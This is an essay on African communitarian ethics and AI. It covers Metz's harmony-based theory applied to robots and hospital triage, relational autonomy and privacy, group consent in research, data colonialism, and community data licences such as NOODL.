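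Under the heading "family first", Metz considers a household robot that can save either its owner's mother or a visitor. Many African ethicists think that people should save their own mothers. A utilitarian would toss a coin if the outcomes were equal, and save the visitor if that were even slightly better. Metz wants the robot to save the mother by default. Utilitarians can plausibly reply that people know their own families' needs best and that life without special loyalties would be bleak, so owners should be free to program loyalty into their robots. This reply supports the right setting, but a son who saved his mother because family loyalty benefits society would have overlooked the reason that their relationship itself gives him.

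The last argument concerns self-sacrifice. A hungry mother gives her food to her hungry son, although she would have benefited more from eating it. Act-utilitarianism forbids this because it counts her welfare and his equally. Metz thinks that she may do it, and that a parent may likewise set a care robot to rescue a sick child before the parent in a fire. A utilitarian could point out that parents who outlive their children suffer dreadfully, so saving the parent will rarely produce more welfare. When it would, the utilitarian can only say that the mother acts wrongly but deserves no blame, and most people would deny that she acts wrongly. This is probably the strongest of Metz's arguments, but it also has the narrowest scope, because it applies to machines whose owners can put their own welfare at risk and not to systems that decide between strangers.

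Utilitarianism also has some support within African philosophy. Metz, in *Developing African Political Philosophy*, quotes Gyekye's early view that for the Akan the good is "identical with the welfare of the society". Woodard sketches a utilitarian theory that evaluates shared practices instead of single acts. On this theory, people should greet their elders because greeting is part of a practice of respect that is worth keeping because it makes lives go better. Metz objects that nobody in the African literature proposes such a two-level theory. Woodard answers that Gyekye's Akan informants called patterns of behaviour, as well as individual actions, good because of their effects on well-being. A utilitarian of this sort could accept most of Metz's verdicts about robots and cars but disagree with him about why they are correct.

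### Who gets the last hospital bed

Metz suggests that Kantians, who hold that nobody may treat a person merely as a means, can accept the arguments from dignity and self-sacrifice but perhaps not those from group rights and family. Utilitarian, Kantian and harmony-based rules would differ in a hypothetical case where a public hospital uses software to decide who gets its last intensive-care bed. A utilitarian rule would give the bed to the patient whose treatment would add the most well-being. A Kantian rule would regard all patients as equal in dignity, go by medical need and draw lots when needs are about equal. A rule based on harmony would respect every patient's capacity for relationships but give some extra weight to patients with whom the hospital already has a relationship.

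If Amina will almost certainly die without the bed, while Ben would probably recover on an ordinary ward, all three rules give the bed to Amina. The utilitarian rule does so because she gains more, the Kantian rule because she needs it more and Ben has no claim that outweighs hers, and the harmony rule because turning her away would show indifference to her life. According to a Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of Metz's views, ubuntu can support the same intuition as Western theories for different reasons. Those reasons still affect how the hospital should treat Ben. A utilitarian would have staff sit with him and explain the decision if that was a good use of their time. A Kantian would say he is owed an explanation he could accept. A proponent of the harmony view would say he is also owed company and sympathy, because the hospital's relationship with him continues after the software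 allocates the bed.

The rules give different verdicts when patients' needs are close. Grace has been a patient of the hospital for twenty years, and Daniel arrived from another province this morning. Both will probably die without the bed, and it would improve Daniel's chances slightly more. The utilitarian rule chooses Daniel, the Kantian rule draws lots, and the harmony rule would probably choose Grace. In Okyere-Manu's collection, Metz discusses a similar case, in which a doctor has programmed a robot to nurse a long-standing patient. He writes that it would be wrong to let the robot neglect that patient whenever another doctor's patient had marginally greater needs.

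Now suppose Grace has a large family who depend on her, Daniel has no friends or relatives, and they are otherwise alike. The 2007 principle favours Grace, because her survival would preserve more harmony. A utilitarian would probably agree, after counting her family's grief. On the 2022 theory, Daniel's capacity for relationships is as great as hers, so his isolation is no reason to let him die. This is the clearest practical gain from the change in the theory.

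The capacity creates its own difficulty, however, if one of the patients has severe dementia. Metz holds that human beings who can no longer identify with others or show solidarity have only partial moral status, above that of animals but below that of other people. He also holds that it is wrong to sacrifice the urgent interests of a being with full status to those of a being with partial status. No hospital should adopt the harmony rule in this form, because software that followed these two claims would rank a patient with advanced dementia below any otherwise similar patient, before considering how much the bed would help each of them. A Kantian who bases dignity on the ability to reason has the same problem. A utilitarian might also choose the other patient, but only if that patient stood to gain more.

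Grace's case raises the question of whether partiality belongs in a public system. Metz gives little support for putting it there. When he explains the appeal of utilitarianism, he says it is patently unjust for officials to spend public money on their own families at the expense of the general welfare. His 2022 theory is about how individuals should treat each other, and he leaves the justice of institutions for a later book. If the staff's relationships counted, a nurse's cousin would go to the front of the queue, which most people would call corruption. The hospital's own relationships seem more respectable, but the software would have to infer them from past records. People who lived too far away or could not afford the bus fare would have the shortest records, so the rule would penalize them for having had less care before.

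One solution is to leave partiality to the people around the system. Grace's doctor can argue for her, check that the software has her details right and sit with her if she loses, just as a good lawyer is loyal to a client while the judge stays impartial. The software should ignore how long anyone has been a patient. This preserves most of the appeal of "family first" and still gives Daniel a fair chance.

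### Segun on the threat from AI itself

Better rules for machines may not be enough if the machines weaken the relationships the rules are meant to protect. Segun, who prefers Metz's interpretation of African ethics to the one based on self-realization, argues that AI as companies now build it weakens these relationships in two ways. "Negative added values" are harms that arise when developers think only about a business problem. For example, recommender systems keep young people watching a screen instead of seeing their friends, and hiring software passes over good candidates who did not attend a famous university. "Absent values" are things a community needs that the developers never considered.

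Segun's best example of an absent value comes from Nigeria. In October 2020 protesters posted pictures of police abuses on Facebook, and its automated moderation labelled them false and deleted them. He says Facebook had created the moderation algorithms to deal with disinformation after the 2016 American election. The example fits Metz's theory well, because people can't show solidarity with victims they never hear about.

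Segun also argues that AI violates dignity. Facial recognition reduces a person to measurements such as the width of the nose, and a false match can send someone to jail, away from family and friends. He objects that COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will offend again, cannot tell whether a person has the capacity to relate well to others. But if everyone has that capacity by nature, a court does not need to detect it. His better criticism is that a score based on a defendant's history leaves little room for forgiveness and reconciliation, which Metz counts among the main aims of African justice.

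The evidence for a general decline in communal values is weak. Segun cites a finding that young adults who use social media are three times as likely to be depressed, but lonely people may use it more. He also cites survey data showing that younger Africans go online more than older ones, but this does not show that they have become more individualistic. Phones also let migrant workers talk to their parents every evening. His examples make a good case against particular products, but a liberal who cares about fair hiring and accurate policing would also object to most of them.

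### Dissent, conformity and patriarchy

The Nigerian protesters also pose a problem for harmony. They were causing discord, and a platform that tried to maximize harmony might have deleted their pictures on purpose. The case illustrates a familiar objection, that ubuntu neglects individual freedom, which some writers call its "dark side". Oyowe makes this objection to Metz, arguing that a theory cannot secure individual freedom and rights if its most fundamental value is communal harmony. If rights matter only because they serve harmony, harmony will override them when the two conflict.

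This objection is strong against the 2007 principle but weaker against the 2022 theory, which makes the individual's capacity fundamental. That change, however, makes Oyowe's other suspicion, that Metz is drifting towards liberalism, more plausible. The better the theory protects a dissenter, the more it resembles a liberal theory of rights. It remains distinctive mainly in its positive duties to seek people out and share a life with them.

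Metz answers the charge of conformity by arguing that forced unity is not harmony. Identity requires cooperation, in which people take account of each other's aims, so villagers who obey a chief out of fear do not have it. He adds that even if people have a duty to come closer to others, it doesn't follow that anyone may force them to. A hermit who refuses all company may be doing wrong and still have a right to be left alone. Metz makes a similar point about marriage, saying he would want a wife who had chosen him freely and could have chosen otherwise.

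Feminists can reply that families and villages seldom need force. A woman may defer to her husband because everyone she respects expects it, and because she would lose their affection if she stopped. Metz cites a 2014 article by Oyowe and Yurkivska on whether a communitarian concept of personhood can be both relational and gender-neutral. If people become persons by fulfilling their roles well, and a wife's role includes obedience, then a woman earns her standing partly by obeying.

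Metz rejects sexism. He acknowledges that African traditions have often reserved some schooling and jobs for one sex, and says that a moral theory should not include this, because philosophers around the world would now judge it mistaken. But his list of twelve judgements includes the claim that it is wrong not to marry and have children, and according to Woodard the 2022 book keeps it. In Ukpokolo's collection Metz specifies a heterosexual spouse, and notes that many Africans welcome polygamy because it produces more children. He explains the judgement by saying that new children enlarge the "we", though women do most of the work this requires. Metz thus counts one traditional belief about the sexes as evidence for his theory and rejects another, based on what a global audience would accept. A feminist critic could fairly ask why the duty to marry passes that test.

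The theory can condemn patriarchy. Metz counts subordination as unfriendly, even when the subordinate has learned to be content. A contented wife may identify completely with her family, but solidarity also requires the family to advance her good, which includes her development as a person and not just her mood. If her husband or the elders decide what is good for her, patriarchy continues in the name of care, so women need a real say in that decision. The theory is weaker where no individual is clearly at fault, as with an inheritance custom that everyone follows and nobody chose. Metz concedes that his account, which deals with conduct between individuals, does not easily justify anger at structural injustice. He welcomes the philosopher Mary Carman's proposal to treat institutions as agents of a sort, which can themselves disrespect people.

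Software can detect discord much more easily than subordination. An AI moderator for a large message group in the speakers' district, for example, might hide posts likely to start a quarrel. If a widow wrote angrily that her late husband's brothers had taken her land, and the brothers' posts were polite, the moderator would hide hers. On Metz's 2022 theory this would be a mistake, because the brothers broke the relationship when they took the land, and her anger is a reasonable response. But to avoid the mistake, the moderator would need information about who took what from whom, which the tone of the messages does not provide. A designer who wants to promote harmony in Metz's sense therefore cannot measure it by how little people quarrel.

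## Autonomy, consent and privacy when people's data are connected

If the widow told the AI moderator who had inherited her husband's land, she would also disclose facts about his brothers, who might well object. Most data protection relies on notice and consent, in which an organization explains what it wants to collect and why, and the individual then decides whether to agree. This works well when a piece of data is about one person. But Connected by Data, a British campaign group, quotes an argument that firms value data mainly for what they can learn about groups by combining many people's records.

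### How one person's consent reveals facts about others

Genetic data is the clearest case. A woman who consents to a test and learns that she carries the mutation for Huntington's disease has almost certainly inherited it from a parent, so each of her siblings has about an even chance of carrying it too, although they did not consent to the test. *You Still See Me* (2024), a critique of data protection in AI, uses genetics to illustrate the "collective influence" of data, and cites the breach that the testing company 23andMe announced in 2023. The attackers logged in to about 14,000 accounts and used features that connect relatives to obtain information about nearly seven million customers.

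Sharing a contact list discloses other people's data more directly. Suppose a market trader borrows money through a phone app that asks for access to her contacts. She taps "agree", and the lender receives the names and numbers of 400 people who have never heard of it. If she pays late, the lender can message her pastor and her mother-in-law.

The speech company's recordings reveal nothing about a particular neighbour until somebody plays her voice to the finished model. In *Predictive privacy and collective data protection*, Mühlhoff (2022) describes how this happens more generally. Many users disclose a sensitive fact along with ordinary data such as their location or browsing history. A model learns which patterns in the ordinary data go with that fact, and a firm can then predict it about anyone whose ordinary data it holds. Mühlhoff argues that using such predictions to make decisions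 about people violates their privacy, even if nobody has stolen or de-anonymised any data.

A defender of notice and consent could argue that the lender should have to ask the 400 contacts for consent. Requiring relatives' consent for a genetic test is less attractive, since a brother could then prevent his sister from learning about her own health. For the speech model, the natural answer is to regulate its use, so that a call centre would need a caller's consent before identifying her language. That rule would protect the neighbour without giving any rights to the group.

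Many privacy specialists also treat predictions about people outside a dataset as a separate problem. In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), 11 of 13 experts agreed that a measure of disclosure should cover only people in the dataset, and that penalizing accurate predictions about anyone else requires a broader ethical framework. According to the article, a legal ban on such inferences would probably face free-speech challenges in the United States. There is also a moral reason for caution. A study showing that smoking causes cancer lets an insurer infer something about every smoker, including those who took no part, but few people think each smoker should have been able to stop the study. Anyone who objects to inferences about the 40,000 speakers has to explain how the speakers' case differs from the smokers'.

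### Relational autonomy

The trader's own consent is also doubtful. She read and understood the notice, but she needed stock for her stall by Friday and no bank would lend to her. Mhlambi and Tiribelli (2023), in *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, argue that AI ethics overlooks many such cases because it defines autonomy as rational self-determination, an idea they trace to liberal Western philosophy. Tiribelli, in *Inequalities and artificial intelligence* (2023), notes that guidelines often define autonomy even more narrowly, as control over one's information or the freedom to withdraw consent.

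On this view, the usual definition of autonomy misses two ways that injustice harms people. Injustice can leave them with only bad options, and it can shape their judgement so that a seemingly free choice merely rationalizes their oppression. Mhlambi and Tiribelli argue that these harms often continue the legacy of colonization and fall hardest on people who are already marginalized. They propose relational autonomy, which treats self-government as a capacity that social relations make possible and can also damage. A designer who accepted this idea would consider the conditions in which people choose as well as whether they clicked "agree".

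The argument is stronger against the guidelines than against liberal philosophy. Liberals have long held that threats invalidate consent, and many would say the trader mainly needs a fairer lender, which doesn't require a new definition of autonomy. The relational definition is more useful for explaining how the lender harms her afterwards. The lender's messages reveal only that she is behind with a payment, but they damage the relationships she relies on for customers and childcare, which leaves her less able to run her own life.

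Feminist philosophers had already developed relational autonomy, largely against the idea that people govern themselves whenever nobody interferes with them. A wife who defers to her husband without being forced is a counterexample. Some feminists judge her autonomy by how she came to have her wishes, while others also ask whether she has the standing to act on different ones. Moffat (2023) uses relational autonomy to question an ethics of intelligent machines that holds only individuals accountable.

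The African version adds a stronger duty to help. Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022), in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, quote an account in which autonomy "involves the community helping or guiding one" to choose freely the goods that one's plan of life requires. Feminists also value supportive relationships, but this account makes support part of autonomy itself and makes the community responsible for providing it. *Beyond the Algorithm* warns that an accurate AI recommendation in a clinic may ignore a patient's family obligations or her ability to keep to the treatment. On this account, respecting her autonomy would include working out with her, and perhaps with her relatives, how she could manage the treatment.

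Guidance can easily turn into control, however. In *The quest for information privacy in Africa*, Jimoh (2024) quotes a researcher in rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, who could not speak to a mother and child until the father and the grandmother gave permission. The relatives might say they were guiding the mother. A feminist would ask whether she could reject their guidance and still keep their support. A data ethic needs that test alongside the duty to help. Afrika Techno Policy praises Mensah and van Wynsberghe (2025) for a similar combination, using African feminist ethics to criticize patriarchal interpretations of ubuntu.

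### Whether ubuntu leaves room for privacy

In June 2004, South African newspapers reported that the Post Office would sell citizens' names, identity numbers, addresses and telephone numbers, and no law gave people a way to stop it. In *Western privacy and/or Ubuntu*, Olinger, Britz and Olivier (2007) asked what ubuntu could contribute to the privacy law that South Africa was then drafting. They thought ubuntu would contribute little, because they found privacy "glaringly absent" from the literature on it.

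Olinger and colleagues argue that an open community would see a wish for privacy as a wish to hide something. Information from a person's more open relationships would spread until the closed ones could not stay private. They call the result a "Panopticon effect", after the prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They add that people who need the consent of family and clan to arrange their lives lack the autonomy that privacy is supposed to protect.

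Olinger and colleagues also report contrary evidence from a researcher named Scorgie, who holds that people in ubuntu communities treat their thoughts and accomplishments as their own, and that villagers in KwaZulu-Natal who do well in city jobs hide their success from envious neighbours. They treat this secrecy as an exception to the norm in communitarian societies, but it suggests that some villagers wanted privacy and had to work for it. The literature's silence on privacy is also weak evidence, because a book that lists a society's ideals may include little about what people keep from each other.

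Alex Makulilo (2016), in *A Person Is a Person through Other Persons*, rejects the general claim that African culture places no value on privacy. The claim assumes that privacy grows out of individualism, but legal protection for privacy came long after individualism did, and the highly individualistic United States had no general federal data protection law. Makulilo also cites a survey in which 82% of Zimbabwean respondents rated privacy a very important right. He describes how Kenyans have used the mobile money service M-Pesa to investigate their partners. Someone who finds an unfamiliar number on a partner's phone tries to send it more money than the account holds. The transfer fails, but the failure notice names the number's owner.

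Makulilo concedes, though, that traditional African society suffered from "privacy myopia" and that privacy in Africa is principally a liberal import. In his view, Africans came to value privacy as cities and new technology weakened communal ties. He therefore disagrees with Olinger and colleagues about Africa today but largely agrees with them about ubuntu. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Looking Back to Forge Ahead* suggests that scholars found little need for privacy in Africa because they took a European or American concept as their frame of reference.

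Jimoh gives evidence that privacy is older than colonial rule. In a traditional Yoruba compound, families shared a courtyard and a veranda but had walls between their rooms. Among the Amhara of Ethiopia, even relatives would not enter a home without acknowledgement, and people believed that no one had a just claim to information about another person. The Amhara case is more useful for data ethics because it concerns information as well as space. Jimoh concludes that communal life restricted autonomy but left privacy intact.

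This distinction answers Olinger and colleagues' argument from family consent. The mother in KwaZulu-Natal may have secrets that her relatives never learn, even though they decide whether she can join a study. But the distinction is less helpful for drafting data rules, because the mother needs a say in what the researchers do with her information, and having a private life would not give her one.

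Reviglio and Alunge (2020), in *I Am Datafied Because We Are Datafied*, instead ask how privacy should change if the self is relational. They distinguish individual from relational privacy and argue that ubuntu, like other communitarian philosophies, supports the relational kind. Afrika Techno Policy describes a similar ideal of "relational integrity", in which data use is ethical only if the people it affects share responsibility for it and oversee it. When a woman tells her sister about a miscarriage, for example, both have a stake in what a health app does with their messages. This account does not depend on showing that precolonial Africans valued privacy in the modern sense, but it leaves open who decides when the sisters disagree.

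### Group privacy

Group privacy is a community's interest, as distinct from each member's, in controlling what others know or infer about it. In *Open Data, Data Protection, and Group Privacy*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi treats it as a right that the group holds as a group. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) infers that if the data subject is a group, the separate consent of individuals is meaningless, a consequence that Floridi and Linnet Taylor accept.

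Suppose a thief publishes 500 medical files from hospitals all over a country. The thief has violated the privacy of 500 individuals, who need not belong to any particular group. Now suppose a health ministry publishes anonymous figures showing that HIV is unusually common in one fishing village. Nobody can tell which villagers have the virus, so each person's medical information stays private, but employers in the nearest town stop hiring anyone from the village.

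A liberal can describe the lost jobs as discrimination against individuals, and that seems right. Group privacy also answers the question of who should have had a say before the ministry published the figure. The figure isn't about any one villager, so no villager alone could consent to its release. Some secrets are collective in a stronger sense. Jimoh mentions *àrokò*, a Yoruba system of sending messages as packages of symbolic objects that outsiders could not interpret. A person who explained the code to an outsider would expose everyone who used it.

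Even so, a right to prevent every inference would be far too strong. The ministry needs the figures to send medicine to the village, although it could give them to health workers without publishing the village's name. Similarly, smokers can't reasonably suppress a finding that protects them and everyone else. The 40,000 speakers have a better case for controlling how others use the model to identify them, because that use could expose them to the police without benefiting them.

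It is also unclear which groups can hold such a right. Data-Pop Alliance points out that a group can enforce a right in court only if it has legal personality, whereas big data allows firms to profile groups whose members don't know the group exists. For example, an insurer might charge more to people who buy phone credit after midnight, even though they have never met. *A Theory of Group Privacy* argues that such sorting can impair people's autonomy even if they stay anonymous.

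Ubuntu offers the late-night customers less than it offers the fishing village. In Metz's terms, the villagers think of themselves as a "we" and share a way of life, while the customers have only a statistic in common. Many of the groups that firms profile are like the customers, which is a problem for the proposal in *The Future of EU Data Protection Law for Collectives* (2023) that European law could adopt ubuntu as a value to protect groups. Limits on what insurers can do to any individual may protect such people better. If nobody uses the speech model to identify anyone, the speakers' remaining complaint is mainly about ownership and payment.

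### What a health researcher owes at four levels

In *The Ubuntu Way*, Odero, Nderitu and Samuel (2024) propose an ethical framework for AI health research that keeps individual consent and adds a role for the community. They sort ethical concerns into individual, community, national and environmental levels, and set out duties under four principles: communalism and openness; harmony and support; research prioritization and community empowerment; and community-oriented decision-making. A hypothetical team that wants to train software to detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a rural district would have duties at all four levels.

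The team must protect each patient's records, control who sees them and ask for her consent. It should also recognise that her relationships shape her decision and that she may need the blessing of her community or its representatives before she agrees.

At the community level, the team has to make sure the software works on local patients, because developers outside Africa often train such tools on data that include few Africans. The team should involve residents in the design, obtain approval from the community and its gatekeepers, explain how the system reaches its results, and answer to the community if something goes wrong. The community's understanding of benefit and harm takes precedence over the researchers'.

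The national level concerns whether the work has lasting value for the country. Odero and colleagues cite the complaint that many AI projects on infectious disease are short pilots that never become part of African health systems. They would allow research only where the infrastructure exists to distribute the resulting technology fairly. The team would therefore need to know how public clinics would get the software before collecting X-rays.

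The environmental duty extends to people who may live far from the district. The team should consider the electricity its servers use in countries where homes already lack enough power, as well as the mining and waste its equipment involves. At some African dump sites, people use acid baths to recover minerals from discarded electronics, which harms them and their families.

The national duty is probably the most valuable, because it would stop researchers from taking data and leaving nothing behind. If applied strictly, however, it would keep research out of the poorest districts, which lack the necessary infrastructure. A better rule would let the research team help build that infrastructure. The framework is also unclear about whose good comes first. It describes beneficence as the greatest good for the greatest number, but it also says that no community member should go without health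 services. If the software works for most patients but misreads the scarred lungs of former miners, the first principle supports releasing it, while the second supports waiting.

### When leaders and members disagree

Odero and colleagues write that consent often requires the community's approval as well as the individual's, but they don't say what should happen when the two conflict. The outcome depends on how much power the community has.

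| The community's power | Leaders agree, a member refuses | Leaders refuse, a member agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation: researchers must listen to the community but may go ahead | She stays out | She may take part |
| Veto: researchers need the community's agreement as well as hers | She stays out | She cannot take part |
| Consent in place of the individual's: leaders decide for everyone | Researchers may use her data | She cannot take part |

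When the leaders agree to share data and a member refuses, her refusal should stand, because letting leaders hand over her X-rays or voice recordings would treat her as their property. But the speech model will work on her voice even without her recordings, so refusing protects her less than she may expect. For her refusal to be effective, the company would also have to let her opt out of having the model identify her.

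She may also find it hard to refuse once the chief has approved. Researchers should therefore ask her in private and never tell the leaders if she refuses. In the KwaZulu-Natal household, they would need to speak to the mother alone at some point, even if custom requires them to approach her elders first. Privacy from her family would help protect her autonomy.

The reverse case, in which leaders refuse but an individual wants to take part, is harder because leaders can have good or bad reasons to refuse. Suppose the elders block a study of violence against wives, and a woman wants to describe what her husband did. A veto would protect the men she might accuse. But suppose they block a genetic study that would publish the community's risk of an inherited disease, and one man wants to join. If his consent were enough, consulting the elders would do little to protect the community, because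 researchers can nearly always find a few willing volunteers.

The best solution is to let the community veto what researchers publish or build about it as a community, and to let individuals decide what to disclose about their own lives. The researchers could interview the wife and leave out the name of the village. The geneticists could test the man for his own benefit but not use his DNA to describe everyone else. The speech company would need the speakers' agreement as a community, because the company's whole purpose is to model their language. This rule won't resolve every case, because a small village can be recognisable even without its name.

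A veto also requires deciding who can exercise it. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* observes that consent from a group chat would look very different from consent from an ethnic group. Twelve friends can each answer for themselves, but a language's 40,000 speakers need representatives, and a council of elders may include no women and nobody who has moved to the capital. Odero and colleagues call the unclear notion of "community" the biggest limitation of ubuntu, since a community could be local, national or international. They also note that ubuntu has historically often extended only to one's own ethnic group or related ones.

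### Surveillance in the community's name

A government can more easily claim to speak for a community that is vaguely defined. Makulilo reports that African states have passed laws hostile to privacy under the guise of defending national security and the public interest, and that rulers have used surveillance against their political opponents. In 2003, President Yoweri Museveni of Uganda admitted in parliament that he had listened in on a conversation between an opposition member, Cecilia Ogwal, and a rebel commander. A government that already appeals to the public interest could easily appeal to communal harmony as well, though these examples do not show that ubuntu caused the surveillance.

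Surveillance by an intelligence service differs from villagers knowing each other's business, though such a government might compare the two. Villagers can watch each other, but the people an intelligence service watches can't watch it back. The service also has powers of arrest, and it keeps records long after neighbours would have forgotten.

Some proposals for communal data ethics give too little protection against this. In *Towards a Human-Centred Approach to Data Extraction*, Ugar develops care, human dignity and beneficence from ubuntu, and uses them to contest autonomy, privacy and human rights as guides for companies that collect data. Care is a good reason to do more for people than their rights require, but if it replaces those rights, the company or the state decides what counts as care, and the people affected have no grounds to refuse.

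Communal approval should therefore add to individual protection, not replace it, and a government should not be able to give that approval itself. Suppose the police ask the speech company for its model after a riot, to pick out speakers of the language from recorded calls. The interior minister says that the nation is one community and its safety comes first. The company should still need the agreement of the speakers' own council and a legal basis for listening to each caller. The council's agreement should not count if the government appoints its members.

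## Ownership of data and what is owed to those who supply it

The speakers' council might approve the company's project and still ask what the company owes in return. The 300 people who made recordings have already received their hourly pay, so any further claim by them or their neighbours must rest on something other than a contract. African communitarian writers often appeal to reciprocity, the principle that those who contribute to a common product have a claim on its benefits, and those who take from it have continuing duties to the others.

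### How reciprocity differs from a price and from charity

Gyekye illustrates the idea with the Akan maxim "life is mutual aid". The Akan word for mutual aid, *nnoboa*, refers to farmers working on each other's land. A farmer who can't finish a job in time asks his neighbours for help, and they can ask the same of him later. In his 1962 essay on ujamaa, Nyerere quoted a Swahili saying that hosts should treat a visitor as a guest for two days and give him a hoe on the third. In both examples, the person who receives help owes work to those who gave it.

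Once a buyer has paid the market price, the relationship ends and neither side owes the other anything more. A charitable giver can stop at any time without wronging the recipient. In the speech case, the hourly pay is a price, and a gift of tablets to the district school would be charity. Reciprocity would require a benefit that lasts as long as the company profits from the model, such as a free version of it for the speakers.

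On this view, a company that harms nobody can still do wrong by keeping all the benefit from something others made together. The speakers hold the claim jointly because nobody could work out what each of them, or each of their grandparents, contributed to the language. Liberals can reach a similar conclusion. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who benefit from others' cooperation owe a fair share in return. Nozick objected that nobody can create a debt by giving people benefits they didn't ask for, but in this case the company sought the benefits itself.

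The debt must have limits, however. A foreigner who learns the language owes no royalties, and neither does a novelist who sells books in it. Both help keep the language alive by using it, whereas a company could sell its model only to call centres and give the speakers nothing. It seems reasonable to require the company to keep its product available and affordable to speakers, but not to charge it a permanent fee for using the language.

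### The charge of data colonialism

Critics say that firms and researchers who collect data in Africa rarely give enough back. They call this data colonialism, comparing it to the way colonial powers extracted raw materials. Birhane's well-known *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) argues that corporations now seek, for profit, the kind of control that colonial governments took by force, and that they justify it with similar rhetoric, such as "connecting the unconnected". Birhane objects to the business model of large technology companies rather than to AI as such, and praises a Kenyan researcher's model that detects disease in cassava plants.

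In 2016 Facebook announced that it was mapping the population density of most of Africa from satellite images and population data. Birhane's objection is partly about power, because the company made itself the authority on where Africans live. This part of the objection would apply even if the map were accurate and free.

Safaricom, the Kenyan company behind M-Pesa, reported a profit of $620 million in 2019, which Birhane says went into dividends. The British company Vodafone held 40% of the shares, and investors, mainly wealthy foreigners, held another 25%. But the Kenyan government held 35%, so on these figures about a third of the dividends went to Kenya's own treasury.

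The cultural claim is that imported systems impose Western values. Birhane cites research that mammograms, which work well in rich countries, do not effectively reduce breast cancer deaths in Sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, arrive with more advanced disease and have fewer treatments available. This is good evidence that imported tools can fail, but the failure has more to do with patients and clinics than with values. A better example is foreign-led digital lending, which Birhane claims harms older ways of borrowing based on local norms and mutual compassion, though without giving figures.

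These claims call for different remedies. A company could pay people generously for their data and still keep all control over it. Local ownership could keep the money in the country without protecting anyone, as Birhane's own example of the South African surveillance firm Vumacam suggests. Its software, which monitors cameras in Johannesburg, tends to flag black people, especially manual labourers, for "unusual behaviour".

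The comparison with raw materials is imperfect because exporting copper leaves less of it in the ground, while speakers still have their language after a company copies their recordings. But they may lose the chance to build a business on those recordings. Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing*, explains that a firm with plenty of computing power can turn an open dataset into a product and take over the market before local developers can use the same data.

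### Why people refuse to share data

Abebe, Kingsley and colleagues (2021), in *Narratives and Counternarratives on Data Sharing in Africa*, also discuss data colonialism, but they concentrate on what makes data sharing difficult. They reject "deficit narratives", which blame these difficulties on a lack of education, training and technology and reduce Africans to their problems. They accept that money and infrastructure are often lacking, but object that these narratives ignore local expertise and people's good reasons for refusing to share data.

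"Narratives and Counternarratives on Data Sharing in Africa" draws on interviews with ten African data experts from universities, governments, start-ups and think tanks. It tells stories about fictional people and countries, each based on a problem that at least three interviewees raised. Using fiction made it possible to discuss sensitive cases without exposing anyone, and the paper connects this method to African traditions of storytelling.

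In one story, a European charity pays villagers $5 each to answer a half-hour survey about water. It combines the answers with health ministry records, publishes predictions of which places are at risk of water-related disease, and shares the survey data with the government. In another, farmers refuse to give a doctoral student soil samples because they fear the government will claim their land, as an apartheid regime once did. In the last, a researcher collects crop and livestock data for a project meant to help farmers, then starts a company that uses the data.

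Abebe and colleagues identify three main obstacles to data sharing: unequal power, lack of trust and disregard for local context. To illustrate unequal power, they cite a finding that foreign funders provide up to 90% of the money for health research in Zambia, which leaves Zambian researchers little room to negotiate. They recommend putting less pressure on Africans to open their data and giving African researchers time to use it first.

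The water story shows why payment alone is not enough. The charity paid what it promised, but the villagers had no say in what happened next. The livestock story complicates the charge of colonialism, because the person who exploits the farmers works in their own country with a local team. These stories can't show how common such cases are, and they come from interviews with experts, not with the farmers and villagers whose reasons they describe.

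### Open data, individual property and a commons

If other developers also wanted the 300 speakers' recordings, the speakers could make them fully open, each keep their own as property, or pool them in a commons, a shared resource that the community governs by its own rules.

| | Open data | Individual property | Community commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the recordings? | Anyone, for any purpose | Anyone who buys permission from enough speakers | Anyone who accepts the community's terms |
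| Who pays? | Usually a funder, who pays once for the recording | Each user pays each speaker | Outside firms pay or give something else in return, while members use the data free |
| Who decides? | Whoever releases the data, once | Each speaker, about her own recordings | The community's representatives, who can change the terms for future users |

Open data has produced the largest collections. African Business' *Not lost in translation* (2026) reports that Google launched WAXAL, an open dataset covering 21 African languages, in February 2026. A student in the speakers' district could use open recordings without asking anyone, but the best-equipped user may get most of the benefit. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) illustrates this with a story based on conversations with African developers. In the story, volunteers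 help create data in 20 languages, and their funder releases it under CC0, a tool for giving up all rights in a work. A technology giant then builds a translation product that the volunteers and their local schools can't afford.

Under individual ownership, the company would pay speakers directly, and nobody would have to represent them. But the company needs only 300 of the 40,000 speakers, so it can replace anyone who asks for much more than an hour's wage, and the other 39,700 receive nothing. Once the speakers sell, the company may own the whole collection. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) warns that closed datasets can shut out African developers who can't pay and prevent outsiders from checking what the data contain.

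A commons comes closest to reciprocity because anyone who uses the data takes on duties. It also requires more work than the alternatives, since somebody has to set the terms, collect what users owe and decide how to spend it.

### Two licences for African language data

Okorie and Omino designed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) in 2024 with colleagues in South Africa and Kenya. They base their argument for it on *Blind SA*, in which South Africa's Constitutional Court held that copyright law could not treat blind readers as if they had the same access to books as everyone else. They argue that a licence, similarly, should not treat a Nigerian start-up as if it had a large technology company's computers.

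NOODL lets users in developing countries, defined as all those the World Bank doesn't classify as high-income, use and adapt a dataset for free. They must credit its creators and release their adaptations on the same terms. Users in high-income countries must also provide a benefit that the dataset's provider specifies, such as money, access to computers or a share in the work of building products. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a summary from a Kenyan research centre that helped develop the licence, says they must provide this benefit before using the data.

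It is less clear who may sell products. Okorie and Omino say that users in developing countries may sell only outside Africa and the developing world, and CIPIT says the same. That would stop a firm in western Kenya from selling a dictation app to its neighbours, although local firms were supposed to benefit. Tarkowski, however, finds no general restriction on commercial use in the text of the licence, so a cautious start-up would need legal advice until the disagreement is settled.

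The first dataset under NOODL was Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence's *DhoNam* (2025), which contains 51 hours of speech in Dholuo, a language with 4.2 to 5 million speakers in Kenya and Tanzania. In October and November 2025, 59 people read sentences aloud into their phones. Community representatives learned how different licences worked and helped to choose NOODL. The dataset's description is less strict than the licence, as it only "encourages" users in developed countries to support the speakers, for example with scholarships or translation tools.

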